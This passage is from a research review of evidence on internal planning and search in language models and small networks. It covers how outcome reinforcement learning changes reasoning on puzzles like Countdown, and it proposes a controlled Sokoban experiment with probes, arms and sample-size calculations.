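*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the alternatives that search requires. The researchers trained transformers with the design of the smallest GPT-3 from scratch to find paths in graphs. Every graph contained two correct paths from start to goal and one decoy. The researchers asked whether the network's activations, before it wrote its answer, contained information about the correct path it didn't end up taking.

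They compressed the activations and the paths into small sets of codes and measured the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help you predict the other. In graphs with short paths, networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. With paths two steps longer, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the networks solved only 60% of the graphs. The ratio doesn't show how much information the networks held, since 0.76 bits against 0.1 bits and 0.076 bits against 0.01 bits both give 7.6.

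Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness, and it suggests that the networks did more than find one path and ignore the rest. But path merging, which Saparov and colleagues found in similar networks, would also leave traces of every path to the goal. The two correct paths were equally good, so the task didn't require the networks to compare them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured only correlations, so they can't tell whether the information about the second path affected the answer.

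Among pretrained models, the best evidence of alternatives is still Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit". Both candidates were present at the line break, and when one was suppressed, the model used the other. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which two routes compete, and both routes survived. Nobody has reported a similar experiment on Haiku's rhymes. The two words might not interact until the model computes its output, where lowering the probability of one word automatically raises that of others, as with Leela's moves.

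### Destinations and routes

"Decoding a plan" therefore usually means different things in the two kinds of system. In the Sokoban network, researchers decode a route, meaning which way each box will go at each square. In language models, they mostly decode a destination, such as a rhyme or a noun, and then check whether the words leading up to it depend on it. The a/an experiments clearly show a destination shaping the words before it, which is a real form of foresight. But they don't show a model forming and evaluating possible sequences of actions, as planning in the full sense requires. A model could learn which words tend to lead up to "rabbit" without ever representing a complete line.

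The evidence also comes from models well below the frontier. Haiku was a small model even in 2024, and the largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters. Larger models' behavior is hard to predict from these results. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models, but Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

The table sets these studies beside the Sokoban and chess results.

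| Study and system | Target | Distance | Causal test | Evidence of weighing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban network | Direction of each move and push | Whole routes | Editing the plan sent the player along the longer route in 98.8% of cases | Strong: later work found two routes competing |
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | Landing square of the third move, 92% accuracy | Two moves after the present one | Patching that square made the correct first move less likely | Some, from Cruz's later work on two lines |
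| Anthropic's rhyme study, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhyming word | One line of verse | Suppressing or inserting the word changed the line | Two candidates present; no comparison shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | Noun or number; rhyme | One word; one line | Switching off noun features reduced correct use of "an"; steering changed rhymes but didn't prepare for them | None |
| *Where's the Plan?*, three model families | Rhyme | About eight tokens | Patching the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B only | None |
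| Maar and colleagues, 23 open models | Rhyme; noun | One line; a few words | Steering changed the target and the words before it | None |
| Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Later token in a program | Several tokens | Suppressing features changed the program | None |
| Yan and colleagues, two open models | Later numbers in a list | Mostly a few numbers | None | None |
| Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Next moves in a maze | Up to five moves or slightly more, at low accuracy | Patching single layers never changed the move | None |
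| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, small transformers trained from scratch | Chosen and unused paths | Two to four intermediate steps | None | Information about a second correct path; no comparison shown |

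## What reinforcement on outcomes does to small pretrained language models

Hanna and Ameisen suggested that reinforcement learning might push models to plan further ahead than pretraining does. Outcome reinforcement is also the part of current language models' training that most resembles how the Sokoban network was trained, and researchers can use small models to see what it adds.

Many of these experiments use Countdown, a puzzle where the player must reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. With four numbers, there are 1,152 possible sequences of operations, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). A single guess rarely works, but a program can check any answer instantly.

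### One puzzle, four answers

Suppose the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. One round of training works like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to the puzzle, each with its reasoning first. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. **Check.** A program evaluates the final expression and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
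3. **Compare.** The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group's average.
4. **Update.** Training makes every token in the better answers more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. It also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version.

DeepSeek describes this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is:

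Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here are four invented answers to the puzzle. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tries five combinations and ends with 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Ends with 40 + 14 − 20, which is 34 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Ends with 14 + 14, which breaks the rules | 0 | −0.58 |
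| Runs out of space before giving an answer | 0 | −0.58 |

If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the puzzle. A model that solves a puzzle 1% of the time has a 4% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four samples, and a 15% chance in 16.

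The puzzle and the first answer come from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The model tried four wrong combinations before the right one, and in the first it miscalculated 40 − 14 as 10. The reward depends only on the final expression, so training reinforces the failed attempts, and even the miscalculation, along with the solution. A reward for outcomes can strengthen written search in this way because successful answers include trying something, rejecting it and moving on.

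### DeepSeek-R1 and the small replications

DeepSeek applied this loop to its large V3 base model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 updates, with 16 sampled answers per question, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement more clearly than the better-known R1, which also had supervised training on examples of reasoning.

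The loop also works on much smaller models. Lee and colleagues used TinyZero, a public implementation for Countdown, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model came to reason in a rigid format, listing combinations and marking each as a failure or a success. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. They then sampled 32 answers to each new puzzle. At least one was right for 94% or more of puzzles with three or four numbers, 68–75% of those with five and 41–45% of those with six.

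### Why one model learned to backtrack and another did not

The same training can have very different effects on models of the same size. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned estimate of the reward instead of a group average. Both models started with similarly low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

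The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement began. To test whether this explained the difference, they primed Llama, meaning that they briefly fine-tuned it on examples before reinforcement:

- After examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.
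- Examples with the right habits but only wrong solutions worked just as well.
- Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%.
- Further pretraining on mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Similar text with few of these habits did not.

The placeholder result makes it unlikely that Llama only needed space for longer answers. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. The experiment covers one puzzle and two families of models, and Llama might have learned to backtrack by itself in a longer run. Still, it is good evidence that what a model does before reinforcement can matter more than the reward.

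The finding about wrong solutions has a precedent in supervised training. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 written searches for Countdown solutions. Simple search programs generated these searches using 12 strategies, and only 57% reached the target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in the same format, with a target of 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3, which leads to 13 or 7. It then goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1, before trying 2 + 3 = 5 and reaching the target with 5 + 5.

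The model trained on these searches solved 51% of new puzzles. An identical model trained only on direct solutions solved 26%, even though its data contained nearly twice as many correct answers. The first model had already learned to search in writing by imitation, and further training that rewarded correct solutions added 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve when generating the data, but only about 4% of puzzles that none of the 12 search strategies could solve.

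### New abilities or better use of old ones

Does outcome reinforcement create abilities, or does it make a model use the ones it has more often? Researchers usually approach this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its expected pass@k on that problem is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 30%, but its pass@128 has fallen from about 92% to 50%. The model has become more reliable on average, but it can solve fewer problems.

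In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforced models did better than their base models with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, increased. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. In another run, reinforcement raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their reinforced versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models were already capable of the reinforced models' reasoning. Part of their evidence is that base models assign high probability to the reinforced models' answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

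Newer models show the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

When k is high, a model can also pass by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading samples of the reasoning on hard mathematics problems, and they found at least one valid solution for most of the problems they checked. Guessing is more likely to succeed on Countdown. If only one of the 1,152 sequences reached the target, random choice would find it within 128 tries about 11% of the time, and within 1,024 tries about 59%. A high pass@k on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a base model can search.

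*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach is the number of problems that the reinforced model solved but the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the number for which the reverse was true. Yang compared 20 reinforced models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Most of the change came from finishing when the starting model often hit the token limit, and from reliability when it had enough tokens. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of the 144 physics problems that only the reinforced model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

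The main reply is that most reinforcement runs are too short. Yang cites ProRL, 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, which reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison includes a successor, ProRL v2, and attributes all of its gain on physics to finishing within its 8,000-token training limit. This weakens the reply but does not refute it, because the model did not train mainly on physics, and ProRL's original claim concerned a different model and different tasks.

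It is hard to prove that reinforcement gave a commercial model a new ability, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models with 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement never improved pass@128 on problems in the pretraining range. But when they reinforced the model on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which it could occasionally solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the reinforcement problems were already familiar or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that both sides of the debate over whether reinforcement creates new abilities are right,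 but about different levels of difficulty.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B a disguised form of arithmetic and controlled which strategies the model knew. There were two kinds of problem: applying a list of operations to a number, and recovering the starting number from the result. The written examples worked either forward through the operations or backward from the result, and each strategy suits one kind of problem. The table gives accuracy on problems of 6 to 9 steps, although the examples had only 2 to 5.

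| | Forward examples only | Backward examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement on 2–5 steps | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement on 6–9 steps | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

Before reinforcement, the model trained on examples of both strategies used one or the other at random. Within about 40 updates, reinforcement taught it to match the strategy to the problem. Reinforcement also improved how well models carried out a strategy, provided that the problems used for reinforcement were harder than those in the examples. The model that only worked backward went from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit this method, but stayed at about 12% on the others. No model developed the strategy that was missing from its examples.

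Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement can teach a model to combine skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that their model learned to chain three to five problems together only if its earlier examples had included chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that needed both. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new composite abilities by getting better at the parts.

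Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps, and reinforcement raises a model's reliability on each from 60% to 95%. Before reinforcement, the model has about a 0.5% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries. Afterwards, it succeeds 36% of the time on a single try. The model would appear to gain a new ability on pass@128, although it has only become better at steps it could already do.

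A real case from Park and colleagues is just as hard to classify. They removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, or an extension of it, from the reinforcement data, but the model still learned to use these forms. The base model could already write such expressions, but it almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers sampled far more answers than training had used.

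Reward alone was enough to teach the Sokoban network to backtrack, but it did not clearly give any language model in these experiments a way of searching that its earlier training lacked. Llama was the best test of this, and it improved little until the researchers primed it.

### What changes inside the model

If reinforcement mostly selects existing abilities, the mechanisms behind them should already be present in the base model. Lee and colleagues looked for the mechanism that checks answers in their Countdown model. Just before the model marked an attempt as right or wrong, a linear probe on any but the earliest layers could usually predict the verdict with over 90% accuracy. Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when an attempt succeeded. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising a correct answer.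 The researchers found similar components in the base model. They don't claim to have found the whole circuit, since disabling other small sets of heads could also stop the checking.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two would have written different tokens, the researchers identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, such as checking a result, and added a matching steering vector to the base model's activations. This recovered about 76% of the improvement in mathematics for four models trained with reinforcement, but only 11% for four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a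 model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

The 76% probably overstates how much the base model could do by itself, because the method runs the reasoning model at every token to identify exactly where the base model is about to diverge. The researchers also trained the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token at those points. All four reinforced models come from a single project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the contrast with imitation may partly reflect how that project trained its models.

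*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that base models already know how to backtrack. It identifies a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when added to a reasoning model built from Llama, but not when added to Llama itself. The base model therefore had a representation that backtracking could use, but apparently lacked the connections that turn it into behaviour. The reasoning model had learned by imitation, so this doesn't show that reinforcement would build those connections.

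Broader comparisons reveal less about mechanisms. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that activity along models' internal connections on mathematics problems was stronger and more varied after reinforcement. That change could accompany either search or better arithmetic. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which later training strengthened or rerouted mechanisms learned in pretraining, though many of them examined fine-tuning other than reinforcement learning.

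### Search in the text and in the forward pass

Almost all of this evidence concerns search that models write out, though the forward pass still has to choose which combination to try next and judge the result. The searches used to train the Stream of Search model recorded each position and each step back, but not the scores that the programs had used to rank or discard positions. The model had to learn this evaluation without seeing it written down. The heads that Lee and colleagues found do a simpler part of the search. They compare a number already in the text with the target, which doesn't involve predicting the consequences of future moves.

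Reinforcement can lead a model to do some of its work without writing it out. Late in training, the Qwen model in the priming experiments stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just listed attempts until one worked. It still wrote out the candidates but apparently checked them within the forward pass.

When the candidates disappear as well, performance can suffer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Countdown model whose written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, it immediately answered 261 + 278 − 229 + 194, which is 504. Subtracting 278 instead of 229 would have given 406. A model that compared a few alternatives internally could have found this. But we can't tell from one selected failure how often such models succeed.

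Park and colleagues tested how far ahead their models could plan within an answer. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), a model has to commit to the first division before it writes the complicated part. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when it used a division of this shape, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first and 88% when the two sides were balanced. The researchers call this a lookahead bottleneck, and it suggests that reinforcement left the small model with little ability to work out the rest of an expression in advance. But the gap between the first two shapes was only one percentage point in the 3-billion-parameter model and three in the 7-billion-parameter one, and for subtraction the largest model did slightly better on the supposedly harder shape. The models could also reason in writing before giving the final expression, so these scores don't isolate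 what they can plan within a forward pass.

The closest evidence of search outside the text comes from *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a model that reasons through repeated steps in its activations instead of in words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. It was more accurate on these questions, and in 72% of the reversals the answer it abandoned was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. The model seems to be correcting a superficial first choice, but a model can change its preferred answer without comparing sequences of actions, and this one's design differs from that of an ordinary language model.

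No study described here tests whether outcome reinforcement makes an ordinary language model hold several candidate plans in its activations and choose between them. The studies that compared models before and after reinforcement looked for checking, backtracking and general changes in activity while the models could write out their reasoning.

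## How a bridging experiment could be designed

A bridging experiment could test whether outcome reinforcement produces internal search in an ordinary language model. It would train a model with broad pretraining, as frontier models have, on a puzzle with known solutions, such as Sokoban. Researchers have proposed or carried out most parts of this experiment, but nobody appears to have combined them.

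### Proposals and partial attempts

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) make the closest proposal in *Position*. They argue that researchers should work out which algorithms language models learn, and they recommend tasks such as finding a path through a graph because textbook search algorithms provide definite hypotheses to test. They also ask whether DeepSeek-R1's backtracking came from reinforcement learning alone or from worked solutions in its earlier training data.

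In a case study, two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had to judge whether a path through a small tree of rooms was valid. The study treated the two rooms with the most similar activations in each layer as that layer's search step. The resulting sequences matched neither breadth-first search, which checks all nearby rooms before going further, nor depth-first search. On average, 18% of steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. But this method assumes one step per layer, so it would probably miss path merging, which extends many paths at once.

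*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also comes close to a bridging experiment. It trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters in the full sequence of pretraining on chess games, imitating written lines of play, and reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already tended to choose. On hard ones, it could also bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it strengthened some wrong moves too. These results show how the choice of moves changed, but not whether the models compared plans internally.

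Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 tasks and compared training with and without written reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that reasons in activations instead of words. The same causal interventions, applied before and after reinforcement learning, showed that the model didn't rely on the specific content of this unwritten reasoning at either point.

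The experiment below takes its probes and two-route levels from Bush and colleagues, its text puzzles from *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and its comparison of written and unwritten reasoning from Yu and colleagues. The new parts are the combination of five arms (groups of models that get different training), the changes to the puzzles, and the predictions for each arm.

### Models and puzzles

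Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters would be a reasonable choice, since Hanna and Ameisen have used transcoders to study planning in this family. The base versions are preferable because the chat versions of these sizes have already learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models that had been through reinforcement learning. Researchers would need to check that the transcoders still describe each model accurately after further training.

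In the Sokoban task from *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a model sees the whole board as text before each move. Boards measure 6×6 to 8×8 and have one box and one target. Letters stand for the objects on the board, such as A for the player and E for a wall, which makes the model less likely to rely on what it has read about the game. A program finds the shortest solution to each level and rejects any level that needs more than eight moves. The model gets a reward of 1 for solving the level and 0 otherwise. No layout appears in both the training and test data.

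These levels may be too easy to require search. The bridging experiment should add levels that have two boxes or where the most direct push leads to a dead end, and it should mix short and long solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that success depends on the choice of training data even for a simple graph task. A model trained only on levels with long solutions might never earn a reward to learn from.

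A language model also processes the board in order, so the token for an early square can't use information about later squares. Printing the board twice solves this, because every token in the second copy can use the whole first copy. The model should get only the current board and, in the arms without written reasoning, answer with a single move, so that it can't use its earlier moves as notes. This makes the test cleaner but less like the original Sokoban setup, where the network carries its plan from one move to the next.

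### The five arms

1. **Untouched.** The base model gets no further training, only a few solved examples in its prompt to show the format.
2. **Imitation.** The model learns to predict the moves in optimal solutions, without any written reasoning.
3. **Outcome reward with written reasoning.** The model can write before each move and earns a reward only if it solves the level.
4. **Outcome reward with answers only.** The reward is the same, but the model must move immediately.
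5. **Random reward.** The model can write, but chance decides which attempts earn a reward. The share of rewarded attempts matches the third arm.

Training with random rewards can improve a model substantially. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement with automatic checking, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Without the fifth arm, researchers might credit the outcome reward with changes that the training process would have caused anyway.

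The effect of random rewards depends partly on the model being trained, so the random-reward arm is not a neutral control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

The table shows which of the four differences between toy networks and frontier models each comparison isolates.

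| Comparison | What changes | Difference isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched and imitation | The model trains on puzzles, still by predicting tokens | Data |
| Imitation and answers-only reward | The model earns rewards for its own moves instead of copying solutions | Objective, mostly |
| Answers-only reward and reward with reasoning | The model can write before it moves | None of the four exactly; writing adds serial steps, as a change of architecture could |
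| Reward with reasoning and random reward | The reward depends on solving the level | Objective, apart from the side effects of training |
| The same arm at four sizes | Number of parameters | Size, within one family |
| Looped and ordinary model | The model runs some layers repeatedly | Architecture |

The second comparison is imperfect because imitation exposes the model to good moves it might never have tried. A useful extra version would imitate only the model's own successful games. The random arm also differs from the answers-only arm in two ways, so researchers should train an answers-only random version at one size as well.

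The best test of looping would compare two models that differ only in the loop. Varying the number of passes in the research model from Thinking Machines would take less compute, but it would only show the effect of extra passes when the model runs, not the effect of training with a loop.

All five arms start from the same pretrained model, so comparing them can't show whether pretraining itself produces search. Only the untouched arm can provide evidence about that.

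### The measurements, in order

Researchers should measure the solve rate on test levels with larger boards, more boxes and longer solutions than the training levels, and report it separately for each solution length. No test level should be a rotation or reflection of a training level.

Short levels matter most for the answers-only arm. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer loses the content of its chain of thought, it can do no better than a computation of fixed depth, whatever its training. Erasing the chain lowered open reasoning models' scores on mathematics benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. The proof doesn't give the number of Sokoban moves a 14-billion-parameter model can plan in one pass. But if researchers tested only very long levels, the answers-only arm might fail because the model's depth is limited, and they would learn nothing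 about the effect of its training.

Before probing for plans, researchers should check that the model represents the board and its legal moves, because a model that doesn't represent legal moves is unlikely to represent a useful plan. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes linear probes for whether an action is valid and what will be true after it.

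The plan probe would then predict, for each square, whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Accuracy is a poor score for this because boxes never leave most squares. If boxes leave only 4 of 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 94% of the time. Bush and colleagues use macro F1, which scores each of the five possible answers separately, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the scores. That probe would get a macro F1 of about 0.19 out of 1.

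The controls should include probes trained on the raw board, on a copy of the model with random weights, and on simple facts such as the positions of the player and target. The probe should beat all of these on levels where the correct route first leads away from the target.

To test whether editing the plan redirects behaviour, researchers would edit it on levels with two routes, as Bush and colleagues did, and see which route the player takes. They should also make edits with many random vectors of the same size. Bush and colleagues used only five sets of random vectors, and their random edits to the third layer had a success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points.

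Redirecting the player shows that a plan affects behaviour, but search also requires considering alternatives. Researchers should therefore make one route worse and check whether the representation of the other grows stronger before the output stage.

**Gain from extra computation.** The way to give a model extra computation depends on its type. A looped model can make more passes, and a model that reasons in writing can use more tokens. An ordinary model that only gives answers can receive meaningless filler tokens, which allow more parallel work but not a longer chain of steps. The extra computation should improve the model's plan as well as its solve rate. When Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five steps, its plan became steadily easier to decode accurately over the 15 extra ticks of computation that the wait provided.

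For the arm with written reasoning, researchers also need to know whether the text matters. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token k and record the probability pₖ that the model would give its original answer at that point. If the full reasoning has T tokens, their score is:

(1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. In an invented example with four tokens, the probability is 25% after each of the first three and 90% after the last, which gives a score of about 0.18 using natural logarithms. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is zero, and the model's answer was probably fixed before it started writing.

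After reinforcement learning, 18 of Yu and colleagues' 40 tasks scored below 0.1. On tasks like these, training without written reasoning generally worked about as well as training with it. In the Sokoban experiment, a low score and a high solve rate would be a good reason to look for search in the activations. But the model might have learned a shortcut instead, so the probes and interventions would still be needed.

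Counting how often the model writes "wait" would be a poor measure of search. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal roughly halved visible backtracking in several model families without changing their accuracy.

### What each view predicts

These predictions extend the three general views to this experiment, and no researcher has committed to all of those in a column.

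| Arm | The findings carry over | They do not | Each conclusion separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Weak plans, clearer in larger models | Probes do no better than the controls | Short plans at some sizes |
| Imitation | Several routes appear, and edits redirect the player | Good results on familiar levels, with a sharp fall on larger ones | A plan may appear without the Sokoban algorithm |
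| Reward with reasoning | Search grows in the activations as well as the text | The gains disappear without the text | The split between text and activations varies with size and puzzle |
| Reward with answers only | The clearest internal search, because the model can't write | Better heuristics, but no competing routes | Search at some sizes or with some mixes of levels |
| Random reward | No new search | No new search, though the solve rate may rise | The effect differs between model families |
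| Looped variant | Each extra pass extends the search | If internal search appears anywhere, it appears here | Loops help more in some arms than in others |

The answers-only arm separates the first two views best. If its models solved larger levels, held two routes at once and switched between them when researchers made one worse, while the random arm showed none of this, it would be hard to argue that outcome reward produces only heuristics. The third view fits many individual results, so it needs a stricter test, which is whether the effect of the reward varies with model size or family by more than chance would explain.

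### How many levels and how many training runs

Suppose that an edit redirects the player in 50% of levels in one arm and 60% in another. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of levels each arm needs is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

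Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 levels per arm.

This assumes that the levels are independent. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type, which they made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs to get eight versions of each. If results for versions of the same design had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 levels would be equivalent to 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 44 independent ones. That was enough to detect the very large effects on the player's route, but detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 1,730 such levels in each arm.

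More levels make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they don't show what another training run would produce. In *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), for example, the confidence intervals for a maze experiment cover variation between test mazes, but each version of the model comes from a single training seed per maze family. The seed sets the random choices made in training. The ranking can depend on it, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) found when the order of two reward designs changed between seeds. (Those agents use a search tool, so "search" has a different meaning there.)

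For a claim about training conditions, the sample size is therefore the number of training runs. If intervention success varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the difference to detect is d, each arm needs about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

To detect a 10-point difference, each arm needs about 10 runs if σ is 8 points, or about 4 runs if σ is 5 points. The true numbers are slightly higher because researchers must estimate σ from the same few runs. Testing whether the reward's effect differs between two model sizes, as the third view predicts, requires twice as many runs per arm to detect a difference of the same size.

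Ten runs of each of the four trained arms make 40 runs at one model size and 160 across all four sizes. A smaller plan would do all 40 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model and only a few at each of the other sizes, but its conclusions about size would be weaker.

### Puzzles seen in pretraining

A model that already knows a puzzle can seem to plan when it is recalling the answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test for this, in which researchers give a model the first 60% of a problem and ask it for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems in the standard mathematics set, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorization is one of three competing explanations for the Qwen model's gains from random reward. The others are that the limit on the size of each update amplifies the model's existing habits, and that stronger models benefit more.

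Newly generated levels prevent the model from relying on memorised solutions, but it may still have read Sokoban guides or solver code. Replacing the familiar symbols with letters hides which game it is but leaves its structure unchanged. Researchers should therefore repeat the main comparison with an OLMo model, whose training data are public, and search those data for Sokoban. Testing a second model family is also useful because training can affect families differently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports large gains for Qwen3-8B even after training that rewarded incorrect answers, while a Llama and an OLMo model stayed at low accuracy.

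### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on one kind of data can leave traces unrelated to how it solves the task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference pointed to words such as "culinary", even though the text was unrelated. An AI agent with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

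The trained arms might carry a constant signal for boxes and walls that the original model lacks, and researchers could mistake it for a plan if they compare the models carelessly. A constant signal can't indicate which way a box will go on a particular board, so researchers should use probes to compare different routes through similar levels. They should also subtract the average difference between the trained and original models and check whether their edits still work.

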